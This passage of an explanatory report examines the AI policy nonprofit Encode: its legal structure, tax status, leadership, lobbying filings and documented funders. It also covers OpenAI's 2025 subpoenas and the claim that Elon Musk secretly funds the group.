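# Encode's funding and governance, and the claim that Elon Musk backs it

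## Encode's legal structure, leadership and board

Encode is a small American nonprofit that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. It began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a network of high school and college students, and has since become a professional advocacy group with most of its staff in Washington. Encode counts California's SB 53 among its successes. That 2025 law requires safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced AI models. Encode also counts similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the defeat in Congress of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

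Encode's opponents make two charges about its funding. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has suggested that Elon Musk, who sued the company in 2024, may secretly fund Encode. Encode denies this, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). The other charge is that Encode belongs to a network of AI safety groups that effective altruists fund. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and some of its donors give heavily to work on AI risk. Both charges are as much about who controls Encode as about its money. Encode's legal form is relevant to both because it determines what the group has to publish and who answers for its decisions.

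### From sponsored project to corporation

Encode dates its founding to July 2020. Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, started the group, and its first campaigns dealt with algorithms in criminal justice and surveillance. Youth groups like this rarely seek their own tax exemption. Instead, they use a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and manages money on a project's behalf. Donors give to the sponsor and can deduct their gifts from taxable income. The sponsor takes a percentage and handles the bookkeeping, bills and tax reporting, and the project spends the rest.

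In 2023 Encode Justice was a fiscal project of Future Incubator, according to InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Future Incubator was then part of Future Coalition, a youth-organising group whose closing notice, *A Bold Transition*, describes it as a sponsorship programme that supported 29 projects and later became an independent nonprofit. InfluenceWatch also lists March On, a left-wing advocacy group, as a parent organisation of Future Incubator.

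A third organization, March On Foundation, probably received the money. It has had charity status since 2017, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *March On Foundation*, while Future Incubator gained that status in 2025, according to the directory's *Future Incubator*. Esther Pang directs both. March On Foundation charges its projects 8% of what they raise, while Future Incubator charges 5% for volunteer-led projects and 8% for those that need to hire.

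Grant records fit this reading. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, backed "Encode Justice" in its 2024 round and listed March On Foundation as the charity receiving the money. In its 2025 round, SFF listed Encode AI Corporation as the recipient, with no sponsor in between.

It is harder to tell how separate Encode Justice was from its sponsor in those years. In one common arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor, whose board is responsible for it. In another, the project is a separate entity, and the sponsor collects donations and passes them on as grants. Future Incubator offers both arrangements and March On Foundation offers only the second, so Encode Justice may have been some form of legal entity before the corporation was created.

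The name "Encode" came into public use before "Encode AI Corporation". On 27 December 2024 lawyers submitted Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) in Musk's lawsuit, asking the court to hear arguments from the group, which was not a party to the case. They called their client simply "Encode", as did Encode (2024) in a press release two days later. The federal lobbying register lists the name Encode AI Corporation with an effective date of 1 March 2025.

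Put together, these records show that money still went through a sponsor in SFF's 2024 round and that the corporation was active by the spring of 2025. They do not give the day of incorporation. A group can incorporate months before it stops using its sponsor, so the corporation may be somewhat older than its first appearance in the register. The certificate of incorporation would settle the matter, but web searches bring up no copy of it. (That is weaker than saying that no state register holds one.)

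Some older pages about Encode that are still online can mislead. InfluenceWatch's description of a Future Incubator project is based on material from October 2023. The old Encode Justice page on the donation platform ActBlue still carries Future Incubator's name, though the page no longer accepts donations.

### Tax status and what the public may see

Encode is probably currently a 501(c)(4), the tax category for social welfare groups, but no IRS record has turned up to confirm this. Congress.wiki, a site that summarises federal lobbying filings, calls Encode AI Corporation a 501(c)(4), but those filings have no field for tax status. On its *Donate* page, Encode doesn't state its tax status or whether gifts are deductible. Charities usually advertise deductibility because it attracts donors, so the omission is slight evidence that Encode is a 501(c)(4). SFF lists Encode AI Corporation in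 a column headed "Receiving Charity", but the same column includes ordinary companies, so the heading doesn't help establish Encode's tax status.

The alternative is 501(c)(3), the category for charities. The two differ a good deal in what a group may do and rather little in what it must tell the public about its donors:

| | 501(c)(3) public charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group |
|---|---|---|
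| Can donors deduct their gifts? | Yes | Generally no |
| May it lobby for laws? | To a limited degree | Freely, in service of its purpose |
| May it back or oppose candidates? | No | Yes, if this is not its main activity |
| Must it file a yearly return that the public can read? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it give the IRS the names of large donors? | Yes | No, since a rule change in 2020 |
| Must it give the public those names? | No | No |

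Most groups claiming federal tax exemption must file a yearly return, Form 990, according to *American Encore Inc*, ProPublica's entry on an unrelated social welfare group. A group uses the form to report its income, spending and assets, and to list its directors and officers with their pay. Very small groups file a shorter version. A group must give copies of its last three returns, and of its application for exemption if it filed one, to anyone who asks.

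Schedule B lists donors who gave, generally, $5,000 or more. Federal tax law lets charities and social welfare groups, but not private foundations or political committees, remove donors' names and addresses from the public copy. The usual justification is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment or lose business if they are named. The US Supreme Court gave weight to that concern in 2021, when it struck down California's requirement that charities give their donor schedules to the state's attorney general.

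Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2025 that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and that this raised legitimate questions. The description is fair, since Encode names some funders on its website but publishes no complete list. The same could be said of nearly every advocacy group in the United States, so an incomplete donor list is not a sign of a hidden patron. Critics may still reasonably want a group that campaigns for corporate transparency to disclose more than the law requires.

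Some of the missing information can be found in foundations' own tax returns, which must list the grants they pay. These returns would show a foundation's grant to Encode even if Encode never mentioned it, but there is no equivalent public record of gifts made directly by individuals.

Web searches turn up no Form 990 for Encode AI Corporation either. Sponsorship and filing deadlines offer an innocent explanation for at least part of the gap. While a sponsor handles a project's money, it normally reports that money in its own return, combined with that of its other projects. A separate corporation whose financial year ends in December has until May to file, and can extend the deadline to November. If 2025 was Encode AI Corporation's first full year, it could have filed that year's return as late as November 2026, and the IRS often takes months to post a return.

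### The people who run it

Revanur, the founder, remains president. Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors, and Nathan Calvin is general counsel. Gandhi has a computer science degree and held technical jobs at NASA, Deloitte and a nuclear energy company. Billen studied data science, political science and Russian. Calvin, a Stanford-trained lawyer, worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another group that lobbies on AI, before joining Encode.

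The staff has grown quickly. Encode had three full-time employees when Goldman wrote about it for Fortune in October 2025. Revanur was not one of them, because she was still in college, and Gandhi's title was vice president of political affairs. By July 2026 Encode's team page listed ten people, though it does not separate full-time from part-time staff. Several of the additions are senior hires. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, had advised the deputy secretary of commerce and worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Seve Christian, who directs policy in California, had been the lead legislative staffer on SB 53.

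Encode's volunteers have become less visible. InfluenceWatch counted over 600 student members in 2023, and in its December 2024 court filing Encode called itself youth-led and claimed more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. In 2026, it describes itself on its home page as a small advocacy team.

None of these people has to be a director. The board of an American nonprofit corporation has final authority. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the budget and deals with conflicts of interest. Directors owe the organisation a duty of care, meaning they must inform themselves and use reasonable judgement, and a duty of loyalty, meaning they must put its interests before their own. Lawyers often add a duty of obedience to the organisation's stated purpose. A large donor can attach conditions to a gift or decline to give again, but gets no vote unless the bylaws grant one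 or the donor joins the board.

Encode has itself argued in court that these duties matter. In a proposed brief of December 2024, it relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The argument concerned the board of OpenAI, which was then planning to move control of its business from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Whether the same case law governs Encode's directors depends on where Encode incorporated and whether it is a charity, but most states impose broadly similar duties.

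The names of those directors are unknown. Encode lists no board on its team page or home page, and searches have found no return or state filing that would list one. A nonprofit's president often sits on its board, so Revanur may well be a director, but that is a guess. This is perhaps the easiest gap in the public record on Encode to close, because any full Form 990 publicly lists directors' names, though not donors' names. Until the directors' names are available, outsiders cannot check whether a funder, or someone close to one, sits on the board.

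### The federal lobbying register

Federal lobbying reports are a source of information about Encode other than its website. Encode supplies the information itself, but federal law penalizes false reports. On 21 July 2025, Gandhi submitted the report for April to June (U.S. Senate, 2025). It lists two lobbyists, Gandhi and Billen, and gives a good-faith estimate of $50,000 for Encode's lobbying expenses that quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000 as the rules require.

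The bills in the report match Encode's public statements about its work. Gandhi and Billen lobbied on the provisions of that summer's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have overridden state AI laws. They worked on the Take It Down Act, against sexual deepfakes and other intimate images posted without consent. They also lobbied on the annual defence bill, where the issues were the risk of weapons of mass destruction and a Pentagon research programme on AI reliability.

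Encode began using outside lobbyists that autumn. TheGroup DC registered to lobby for it from September 2025, and by June 2026 the firm's filings for Encode totalled $90,000 across three reports, according to Congress.wiki. A second firm, HillNorth, had also registered by April 2026 and reported no spending, which under the rules can mean any amount below $5,000 in a quarter. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include the fees it pays to outside firms in its own total, so adding these sums to Encode's total would count the fees twice. The single report from that summer cannot show whether Encode's spending grew with its staff, but its in-house totals after June 2025 would.

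Encode's known spending is small compared with that of the industry it wants to regulate. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is 24 times what Encode reported for the second quarter of 2025. Google spent $3.57 million. The comparison leaves out state lobbying, which the federal register does not cover, though Encode has won its best-known laws at the state level.

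Lobbying on this scale doesn't show Encode's tax status either. A charity can choose a formula that lets it spend 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending on lobbying, and a declining share of the rest. If it spent $1.5 million a year, it could put up to $225,000 toward lobbying, enough for $50,000 a quarter and a little state lobbying.

A lobbying registrant must name any outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. Encode added no such organisation in its July 2025 report. If Encode complied with the rule, this is some evidence that no competitor was directing its work in Congress that spring. It is not evidence about donors who took no part in the planning, and the rule does not cover individuals.

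## Who funds Encode

Encode lists seven institutional funders as examples on its donation page: SFF, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. It says individuals donate too, but doesn't name any. It gives no amounts or dates, so readers cannot tell a major backer from a foundation that made one small gift years ago. Some of the missing amounts are in the funders' own records, mainly those of SFF and FLI.

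### What Encode accepts and refuses

Encode has a "strict policy" against taking money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. It accepts gifts from those companies' rank-and-file employees, and reports that staff at all of them have given. Taken literally, that means some OpenAI employees have donated to Encode, one of the company's more persistent critics. Musk runs a frontier AI company, so a donation from him would break the policy.

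Investors in AI companies could donate, since Encode does not mention them, and former executives could give as soon as they left their jobs. The term "rank-and-file" is also vague, because a senior researcher who manages nobody may own shares worth millions of dollars. Outsiders cannot check whether Encode follows the policy, since the law does not require it to publish donors' names.

Gifts from employees could soon matter more. Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a competitor of OpenAI, has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Encode's policy rules out gifts from the company, and from the founders while they are executives, but it allows gifts of any size from an engineer whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares.

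### The Survival and Flourishing Fund grants

The largest recorded sums come from SFF's yearly rounds, in which SFF organises the selection and Jaan Tallinn pays. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and has become one of the main donors to work on AI risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, assessed applications in three panels. Six sat on a general panel, the Main Track. Three sat on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Every panel could recommend money for any eligible applicant.

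For each applicant, a recommender drew up a marginal utility function, which estimated how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the group already had. For example, the first $100,000 might let a small group hire a policy director, while the tenth $100,000 might achieve much less. Recommenders revised their estimates as they talked to one another. Tallinn drew up similar functions for the recommenders, setting how far he would defer to each. Software used these numbers to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could adjust the results before settling on final amounts.

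The software also works out what an imaginary recommender would fund if it held the average of everyone's views. An applicant's total is the sum of this figure and the three panels' figures. Encode's results for 2025, and those in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), were as follows:

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $0 | $12,000 |
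| Freedom Track | $21,000 | $504,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Imaginary average recommender | $29,000 | $0 |
| **Total recommended** | **$50,000** | **$516,000** |
| Part of the total awarded early, as a speculation grant | $10,000 | $234,000 |

Encode's total grew tenfold, while the round as a whole grew from about $19 million to $34 million. Nearly all of Encode's increase came from the Freedom Track, whose three recommenders in 2025 were the AI ethicist Nell Watson, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and a third person who chose to remain anonymous. SFF does not publish each recommender's figures, so one of them may have accounted for most of the recommendation. Enthusiasm for Encode appears not to have been widespread, since the imaginary average recommender gave it zero. That is not unusual, because SFF designed the process to favour applications that excite at least one recommender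 over those that everybody mildly likes.

SFF awards speculation grants before a round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide to the 2026 round, Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these grants, and most recipients have the money within a month. SFF counts the grant towards the final recommendation, so Encode's $234,000 is part of the $516,000. The advance was large by SFF's standards, since most groups on the 2025 list received less than $100,000 this way.

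The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warns that Tallinn may not complete some recommended grants if the logistics prove too difficult or slow. Encode's speculation grant, which came earlier, seems certain to have been paid. When SFF announced its 2025 results, its totals showed only about $50,000 in unpaid speculation grants, excluding those that depended on matching donations. Encode's grant had no such condition and was far larger than $50,000, so Encode must already have had the money. The other $282,000 was still to come, and no public record confirms that it arrived.

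Tallinn is again the funder of the 2026 round. SFF expected to announce the main recommendations in September, but web searches in early December found no page listing the results. It is unclear whether Encode applied or received anything.

### The Future of Life Institute and the youth funders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, recommended $250,000 for Encode's general support, according to its grant record *Encode*, published on 1 February 2025. The award was made in 2024, since the grant also appears in FLI's *2024 Grants*, but FLI does not give the month.

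FLI's money comes largely from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, donated in 2021. Musk gave FLI money in its early years. Tallinn co-founded FLI, so Encode's two largest documented funders are not entirely independent of each other, although their money came from different people.

The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund pools money from about a dozen donors and gives it to youth groups working on technology. Encode Justice was one of 26 groups that shared $2 million in the first round, which Hopelab announced on 2 August 2023 (Susan Crown Exchange, *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million*). The average grant was about $77,000, but the fund did not publish individual amounts. Encode received a second grant in February 2025, in a round where one-year grants ranged from $50,000 to $125,000 (Susan Crown Exchange, *RT Youth Power Fund Selects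 New Cohort of Youth Leaders*, 2025). Encode was not among the next 24 grantees, named in April 2026 (Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, 2026).

The fund supports groups eligible for 501(c)(3) status, so Encode's absence would make sense if it is now a 501(c)(4). Encode may also have outgrown a fund for youth organisations, or not have applied. SFF's rules are weak evidence against Encode being a 501(c)(4), because for 2026 SFF requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a sponsor that has it. But SFF has recommended money directly to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), so it does not seem to apply the requirement strictly.

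Encode refuses money from corporations, but it has taken grants from the Youth Power Fund, whose backers include the social media company Pinterest. Pinterest's share of those grants was probably small, and the company does not develop frontier models, so this is poor evidence of corporate influence. Still, Encode evidently applies its policy to whoever makes the grant and not to everyone who supplied the money.

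The Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan set up, is a founding member of the same fund, according to its *Responsible Tech Youth Power Fund*. Searches found no separate Archewell grant to Encode, so two of the seven names on Encode's list may refer to the same money.

In June 2024 the Heising-Simons Foundation, the family foundation of Liz Simons and Mark Heising, announced more than $3.1 million for organisations working on technology and society, but searches turn up no figure for Encode. The foundation's tax returns for the right year should list its grant to Encode. Searches also turn up no amounts from the We Are Family Foundation or America's Promise Alliance. Both are mainly youth charities, so large grants from them to an AI policy group would be surprising.

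### How much of Encode's income this explains

The two SFF recommendations and the FLI grant total $816,000. The Youth Power Fund's 2025 grant adds between $50,000 and $125,000. No Form 990 is available to show Encode's total income, so the share that came from these sources is unknown.

If all the SFF money arrived, Tallinn provided 69% of the $816,000, but that is not his share of Encode's budget. SFF and FLI publish their grant amounts and most of Encode's other donors do not, so a tally of published amounts overstates the share of funding that these two provide.

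A rough calculation suggests that Encode relies substantially on money beyond its documented grants. Its team page lists ten people. If all of them worked full-time at $120,000 each for salary, taxes and benefits, they would cost about $1.2 million a year, before rent or outside lobbyists. Some may work part-time, and the staff was much smaller in 2025, but the documented grants would probably still not cover 2026, particularly as Encode must have spent some of them already. The difference could come from Heising-Simons, a new SFF grant, a few rich individuals or many small gifts. Encode could settle the question by publishing a breakdown by size of gift, without naming donors.

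### The funders before 2024

According to InfluenceWatch, an earlier list of funders on Encode's website, from October 2023, included Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations, along with individual donations. InfluenceWatch describes Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, as Encode's main funder in its first years. Searches turned up no amounts for these early grants.

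America's Promise Alliance and the We Are Family Foundation are still on the list. Omidyar Network is not, but its money may have continued to reach Encode through the Youth Power Fund. Omidyar founded the fund with Hopelab and Susan Crown Exchange, according to Susan Crown Exchange's *Responsible Tech Youth Power Fund*, and was one of its backers in 2025, when the fund renewed Encode's grant. The main change since 2023 is that SFF, FLI and Heising-Simons have become funders. SFF and FLI give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI, while Heising-Simons does not specialise in them.

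This broadly matches the change in Encode's work. In 2021 the group supported a national ban on facial recognition and joined the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts in a week of action against its use in schools. Campaigns about biased algorithms and surveillance suited Omidyar Network and a race relations prize. By 2024 Encode was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI models, which the governor later vetoed. SFF's recommendations fit this newer agenda better than the old one. The Fairness Track, whose concerns are closest to Encode's early campaigns, recommended nothing in either round.

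It is harder to say whether money caused the shift. A California senator introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and SFF's 2024 round, held in the second half of that year, included only $50,000 for Encode. The large SFF recommendation came a year later. FLI's grant could have come earlier in 2024. Given these dates, it is more likely that the new funders found a group already moving in their direction and paid for it to grow. But individuals could have given money sooner without a public record, and a group can also change its agenda in the hope of attracting a grant.

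### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Tallinn, a philanthropist, also led Anthropic's Series A, its first large round of outside investment, as Dina noted in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026). The round raised $124 million in 2021. It is unclear how much of his stake he still holds, but even a small part of it would now be worth a great deal.

Encode's largest documented donor, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. This does not break Encode's policy, because he is not an Anthropic executive and he gives through SFF's process as an individual philanthropist, not on behalf of a company.

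The policy still leaves a possible conflict of interest. An Anthropic shareholder could profit if regulation or litigation held OpenAI back. That motive is weak for most of Encode's work, because laws such as SB 53 also apply to Anthropic. It is stronger for Encode's campaign against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which affected only OpenAI.

Tallinn's other giving makes a commercial motive less plausible. In the 2025 round, SFF recommended $1.6 million of Tallinn's money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three times as much as for Encode. That institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which would hurt Anthropic and the rest of the industry. Someone trying to protect an investment in Anthropic would be unlikely to fund it. Concern about AI risk, which Tallinn has expressed publicly for more than a decade, is a much more plausible explanation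 for both grants.

SFF and FLI also gave Encode general support, which it could spend as it chose. Neither funder's published record ties a grant to the OpenAI campaign. Funders can still have influence, though, because a group with few large donors has reason to keep them happy before the next round of grants.

Encode could extend its policy to investors. A practical version would ban gifts from people who hold more than a certain stake in a frontier AI company. Banning gifts from all investors would be unworkable, because anyone with a pension may own shares in Google's parent company. Even with a stake limit, Encode could lose its largest documented source of money, depending on where it set the limit and what Tallinn still owns.

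## OpenAI's subpoenas and the claim that Elon Musk funds Encode

None of Encode's recorded grants came from Elon Musk. In 2025, OpenAI nonetheless used Musk's lawsuit against it to demand Encode's donor records and documents about SB 53. Encode refused to hand over anything.

### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims against him that he quit after the other founders refused to give him control or fold the organisation into Tesla. He has since started a competitor, xAI. Musk first sued OpenAI in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had broken its founding promises by becoming a business.

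In November 2024 Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI until the trial. Encode's amicus brief of 27 December supported only the part of his request that would stop OpenAI from moving control of its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The brief did not support another part, which would have directly helped xAI by stopping OpenAI from discouraging its investors from funding competitors.

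Encode argued that the change would end the nonprofit directors' special duty to OpenAI's mission, since under Delaware law the directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no duty. OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Encode doubted that a company answering to investors could keep this promise. It also argued that control over a technology this important was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price.

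Encode's lawyers told the court, in a standard disclosure in the brief, that no party's lawyer had written any of it and that nobody except Encode and its counsel had given money intended to pay for it. Lawyers who knowingly lie to a court risk sanctions, so this is decent evidence that Musk did not finance the brief. The statement doesn't cover general donations, which Encode could have spent on anything.

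Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief, but in March 2025 she denied the injunction.

### How the subpoenas came about

In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, which the company rejected. He had asked Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to help finance it, according to a court filing reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 9 April, and in August Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk must face OpenAI's allegations that he had tried to harm it, according to Malay Mail (2025).

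The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to seek evidence from others besides Musk. Before an American civil trial, in a process called discovery, each side can demand documents relevant to any claim or defence in the case and can subpoena people outside the lawsuit. If Musk had been attacking OpenAI through other organisations, their records could have helped prove it.

Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI's Jason Kwon later said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that Calvin had received a call beforehand to arrange a time.

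The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September. Calvin told the Standard that he had no documents showing links to Musk, but he held back his full account while SB 53 was pending. He told Goldman that he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and Calvin published his account on X on 10 October. Kwon replied that day and posted the list of documents OpenAI had requested.

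### OpenAI's reasons and Encode's reply

Kwon first pointed to the brief, writing that Encode was among the first outside groups to support Musk in the case and that it was odd for an AI safety organisation to take his side. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting the company. He called the subpoena routine and said it did not accuse or penalise Encode.

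Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the company's nonprofit critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors worth billions of dollars.

OpenAI had grounds to wonder who else Musk was working with, because he owned a competitor, had tried to buy OpenAI and had sought another competitor's help to do so. O'Leary's question about equity also has a documented answer in Encode's case, because Jaan Tallinn, its largest recorded donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit, and Tallinn's investment in it does not connect Encode with Musk.

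The brief is much weaker evidence that Musk funds Encode, since a safety group could oppose the restructuring for its own reasons, as many people worried about AI safety did. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, both supported Encode's position in its press release about the brief. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the change.

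Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, was not involved with it and had not been behind SB 53, and that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to him. Revanur also rejected any suggestion of an ulterior motive. Encode sent OpenAI a formal response refusing to produce documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never answered it. Kwon said that the exchanges with Calvin's lawyer were civil, and that the lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests.

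The two accounts fit together, because the requests went well beyond Musk.

### What OpenAI asked for

*OpenAI #15*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reproduces all nine requests from Kwon's post. Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of the subpoenas and sat on the SFF panel that recommended most of Encode's 2025 grant, but the wording of the requests comes from OpenAI's document.

| Request | Documents about | Limited to particular people or groups? |
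|---|---|---|
| 1 | The founding of Encode | Musk and his affiliates |
| 2 | Coordination on Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, FLI, Meta and Zuckerberg |
| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, FLI, Meta and Zuckerberg |
| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments | Musk and his affiliates |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure, and any change to them | No |
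| 7 | SB 53 and its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | An open letter about OpenAI's restructuring | Musk and his affiliates |
| 9 | Bids to buy OpenAI or its assets | No |

Calvin and Kwon disagreed most about the seventh request. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53, including messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Kwon said the subpoena was not about SB 53, and that lawyers normally start with the word "all" and then negotiate a narrower request.

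The text supports Calvin. OpenAI asked for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentioned Musk only afterwards, as an example of what the demand included. The request does not mention legislators or students, but messages to them about the bill would plainly fall within it. OpenAI's lawyers could have limited the request to Musk's involvement, as they did when they asked about the open letter.

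Kwon is right that lawyers often bargain down broad demands, but that defence is weaker if, as Calvin says, OpenAI did not try to narrow this one after Encode objected. Still, the breadth of the request does not establish that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers technology and law, thought it plausible that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure this was any better.

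OpenAI also denied opposing SB 53. Kwon said it had only offered comments on harmonising the law with other standards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also noted. The company's letter to Newsom asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. This proposal could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law, though the letter didn't ask for a veto.

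FLI, which was on the list, had given Encode a grant, and both groups had criticised OpenAI, so they may well have exchanged messages about the company. Encode's denial that Musk funds it did not answer requests 2 and 3 as far as they concerned FLI, or the demand for a full list of donors. Encode had understandable reasons to refuse, especially where its files might identify former OpenAI employees. But because it refused, OpenAI never tested Encode's denials against Encode's records.

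### The other groups

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas: Encode, FLI, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). All had criticised the restructuring or campaigned over it.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed no brief in Musk's case. This undercuts Kwon's explanation that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for joining the litigation. Page also thought it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief, and noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. Page had worked with several of the groups on a public letter against the restructuring, so he was not a neutral observer. LASST was also closer to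 the case than he suggested, since its founder, Tyler Whitmer, had signed the brief as Encode's lawyer.

Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to evidence of harassment by Musk if its requests were narrow and well founded, but he thought they were neither. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the links to Musk looked speculative and that searching for so many documents would be expensive. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

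Tyler Johnston, founder of the one-employee watchdog The Midas Project, tried to buy legal insurance after receiving OpenAI's subpoena. Every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Kwon had called the group newly formed and asked who was funding it. Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money, Futurism reported. It had raised less than $75,000 in the previous year.

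OpenAI was suspicious of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The name was a coincidence. The couple behind the company told the San Francisco Standard that they had named it after the street's former name.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also critical. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI could fight him using information that was already public, and that it should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

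### What the courts did

OpenAI apparently never tried to enforce its subpoenas against Encode. Under the federal rules, someone who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing, usually within 14 days. They then do not have to hand over the disputed documents unless the side that wants them asks for and gets a court order. Searches turn up no request by OpenAI for such an order. In October 2025 Kwon wrote that discovery had closed, "and that's that".

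No judge seems to have ruled on whether the requests to Encode were proper. Calvin correctly wrote that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct in discovery, but the criticism came in a ruling on discovery into Musk's bid and Meta's part in it. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge blocked further discovery on those subjects for the time being at the end of August 2025. The court had begun to reconsider allowing it after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was seeking. The ruling would have made request 9 hard to enforce, but it did not settle whether OpenAI could ask about Encode's donors or SB 53.

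Musk's claims went to trial in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The nine jurors were unanimous, but their role was only advisory. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (PBS, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict neither supports nor refutes the argument in Encode's brief.

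Searches found no report that evidence about Encode's funding was presented at the trial. This is unsurprising, since Encode had produced no documents and the trial mainly concerned dealings between Musk and OpenAI's other founders, many of which took place before Encode existed.

### Testing the claim

Musk could have supported Encode by giving it money directly, by giving money through another organisation, or by working with it on strategy, and the evidence differs for each.

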